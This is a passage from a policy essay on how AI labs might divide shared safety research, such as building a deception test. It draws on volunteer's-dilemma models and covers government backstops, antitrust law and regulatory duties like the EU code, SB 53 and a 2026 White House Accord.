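The two-volunteers rule works only if the group keeps to it when a single lab volunteers, and the group will be tempted to accept that lab's offer. If the labs foresee this, they will behave as they would under the any-volunteer rule. Drawing lots among all the labs when only one volunteers would cause less regret, but Goldlücke and Tröger show that volunteering can then collapse again if the cost of volunteering is high.

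A default also works only if the chosen lab complies. Battaglini and Palfrey describe a community event that needs three of ten residents to give up an afternoon. The event is worth 0.5 to each resident, and the afternoon costs each of them between 0 and 1. All ten would agree beforehand to draw lots, because each has a 30% chance of being chosen and so an expected cost of at most 0.3. But a resident whose cost is 0.8 would refuse once chosen. If the deception test costs 4, labs that draw lots can rely on the chosen lab, since it would rather build the test than go without. If the test costs 20, they need someone with the power to enforce the result.

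### Calling on just enough of the willing

Battaglini and Palfrey look for the best that a group can do without payments or coercion. They find that, at least for large groups, what they call a volunteer-based organisation comes close to it. The organisation asks members whether they are willing to act. If enough are willing, it picks exactly as many as the task needs and excuses everyone else. If too few are willing, it calls on nobody, so no one contributes to a project that would fail.

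Members who are called on will act, because each knows that the project would fail without it. They may be less honest when asked whether they are willing. A willing lab that claims to be unwilling escapes the work if there are volunteers to spare, but it sinks the project if the group is then exactly one short. Each lab therefore says yes if its cost is below a cut-off, c*. For a task that needs m volunteers,

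c* = b × (chance that exactly m − 1 others are willing) / (chance of being called on after saying yes).

Without an organisation, every volunteer bears the cost even if the group doesn't need its help, so the denominator is 1 and the cut-off is lower. The next table applies the formula to five labs that each gain 8 if the task succeeds. Each lab's private cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

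| Labs needed | Chance of success without an organisation | Chance of success with one |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 76% | 85% |
| **2** | 52% | 68% |
| **3** | 0% | 50% |
| **4** | 0% | 35% |
| **5** | 0% | 33% |

The organisation helps most when the task needs three or more labs. Without it, the labs would do nothing, because each would be too likely to waste its effort on a failed attempt. The organisation removes that risk just by asking for volunteers before anyone starts work.

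In very large groups, the outcome depends on how quickly the number of volunteers needed, m, grows with the size of the group, n. The chance of success approaches 100% if m grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and zero if m grows faster. One member's chance of making the difference shrinks roughly in line with 1/√m, and the share of members willing to act shrinks with it. This share stays above the share needed, m/n, if m/n shrinks faster than 1/√m, which means that m must grow more slowly than n^(2/3). The chance of success therefore approaches 100% for a task that always needs one or two volunteers, but zero for a task that needs a fixed fraction of the group.

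The same dividing line applies with or without an organisation, but an organised group's chance of success falls much more slowly as the group grows. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, where m is 0.2 × n^0.85, unorganised groups of 200 or more never succeed, while organised groups with over 10,000 members still succeed more than 20% of the time. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, so the results for small groups matter more for them than the limits for very large groups.

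Asking all labs at once may also be better than letting them sign up one by one. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, study groups whose members can wait and watch one another commit. Very large groups succeed almost immediately or not at all. In smaller groups, there is always some chance that commitments stop before the group has enough, after members have already made sacrifices.

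### Dividing a research agenda

Labs with several shared tasks could assign them all at the same time. Suppose five labs face five tasks, each worth 10 to every lab and costing 4 to the lab that does it. Each lab gets 46 if each takes one task, but can expect only 30 if they leave all five to the symmetric equilibrium.

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could assign the work. It could publish a list of tasks, ask each company which ones it is willing to do, and assign the rest by lot. Companies could swap tasks later if their costs changed. Each would have to report its progress, so that rivals would notice if it gave up. However, the list could include only problems that somebody had already noticed and was willing to reveal.

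### Governments as provider of last resort

A government institute could instead promise to do whatever the labs leave undone. The UK's AI Security Institute already evaluates models and funds alignment research, so it has some of the staff and contacts it would need.

If the institute firmly promised to build the test whenever no lab did, the labs would probably leave the work to it. With a benefit b of 10 and a cost c of 4, a lab gets 10 if the institute builds the test and 6 if the lab builds it. Asking the labs first would not help, because each would decline, and taxpayers would then pay for work that a lab would have done without the promise. That may be acceptable if the institute works as well and as quickly as a lab would, but it often won't on tasks that depend on unreleased models or a company's own training methods.

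Labs will also wait for an institute that has promised to step in but is slow to do so, just as they would for a rival that had promised to act by a certain date. The institute's promise is least likely to cause delay for tests that would cost a lab 20 or 50, since no lab would build those anyway. For cheaper tests, the institute could draw lots among the labs and lend the chosen one some staff.

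### Competition law

Any plan that divides work among competitors raises questions under competition law. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

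Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. If the courts accept this view, a lab could still volunteer, but a joint pause would be illegal without the government's help.

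Dividing up safety research should be easier to defend than a pause, because it does not have to delay or worsen any product. US law gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of the venture do not face the usual triple damages. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests.

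An agreement that assigns a piece of research to one company also excuses the others from doing it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's big carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI research plan could cause this kind of delay if it let the other labs stop working on a problem and put no pressure on the lab responsible for it. Leaving every lab free to work on any task and publishing the results would reduce both the legal risk and the risk of delay.

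Antitrust law may change. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption in July 2026 for AI labs that share information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included arguments both that existing law was enough and that companies needed clearer guidance. Until that is settled, the labs would not have to agree among themselves if a government assigned the tasks.

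### Duties on every developer

Governments have mostly imposed the same duties on all large developers. The three main examples differ in legal force.

| Measure | Legal force | Main duties for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025)** | A voluntary way of complying with binding duties in the EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from its most advanced models, secure their weights and report serious incidents |
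| **California's SB 53 (2025)** | State law, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers |
| **White House Accord (September 2026)** | Voluntary | Monitor its models, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review compliance |

The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and under its original timetable the European Commission could start fining developers a year later. A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, still has to meet the act's requirements another way. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

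The United States has no equivalent federal law. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework, but it had not become law by July. At the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Congress had also tried to override state AI rules, so SB 53's future depends partly on whether a later attempt succeeds.

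The Accord originally had no dates, but in early December its six signatories agreed to several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Duball found no announced way of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

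Uniform duties suit weakest-link tasks such as securing model weights, because a rule that covers every lab means no lab can leave the work to another. The main gaps are developers the rule does not cover and duties that nobody enforces.

These duties do less for research that one lab could do for all, because none of the three measures makes a particular company responsible for inventing a better deception test. They may still help indirectly. Suppose a regulator requires every lab to test for a certain kind of deception, and a lab without a suitable test would lose another 10 in delayed releases. The test is then worth 20 to each lab instead of 10. With a cost of 4 and five labs, the chance that nobody builds it falls from 32% to 13%, though each lab can still wait for one of the other four to build it.

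The wording of the duty could also discourage new research. Under the EU code, developers should use state-of-the-art evaluations. A lab breaks no rule by not running a stricter test that doesn't exist yet, and if it invents one, it and its rivals may have to meet the new standard. A regulator could avoid this by naming the dangers that labs must be able to detect, instead of relying on whatever tests are available.

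Outside auditors might do some of the shared work. An auditor with six clients could spread the cost of a new test over all of them, so it has more reason to build one than any single lab does. It also has a reason to keep the test private, since other auditors could use the test to win away its clients.

The roadmaps due on 31 December could help divide up research. Together, they might show that four companies plan to build much the same monitoring tool and that some other problem is in nobody's plans. However, the commitments Stan lists do not include comparing the roadmaps or assigning the work missing from all of them.
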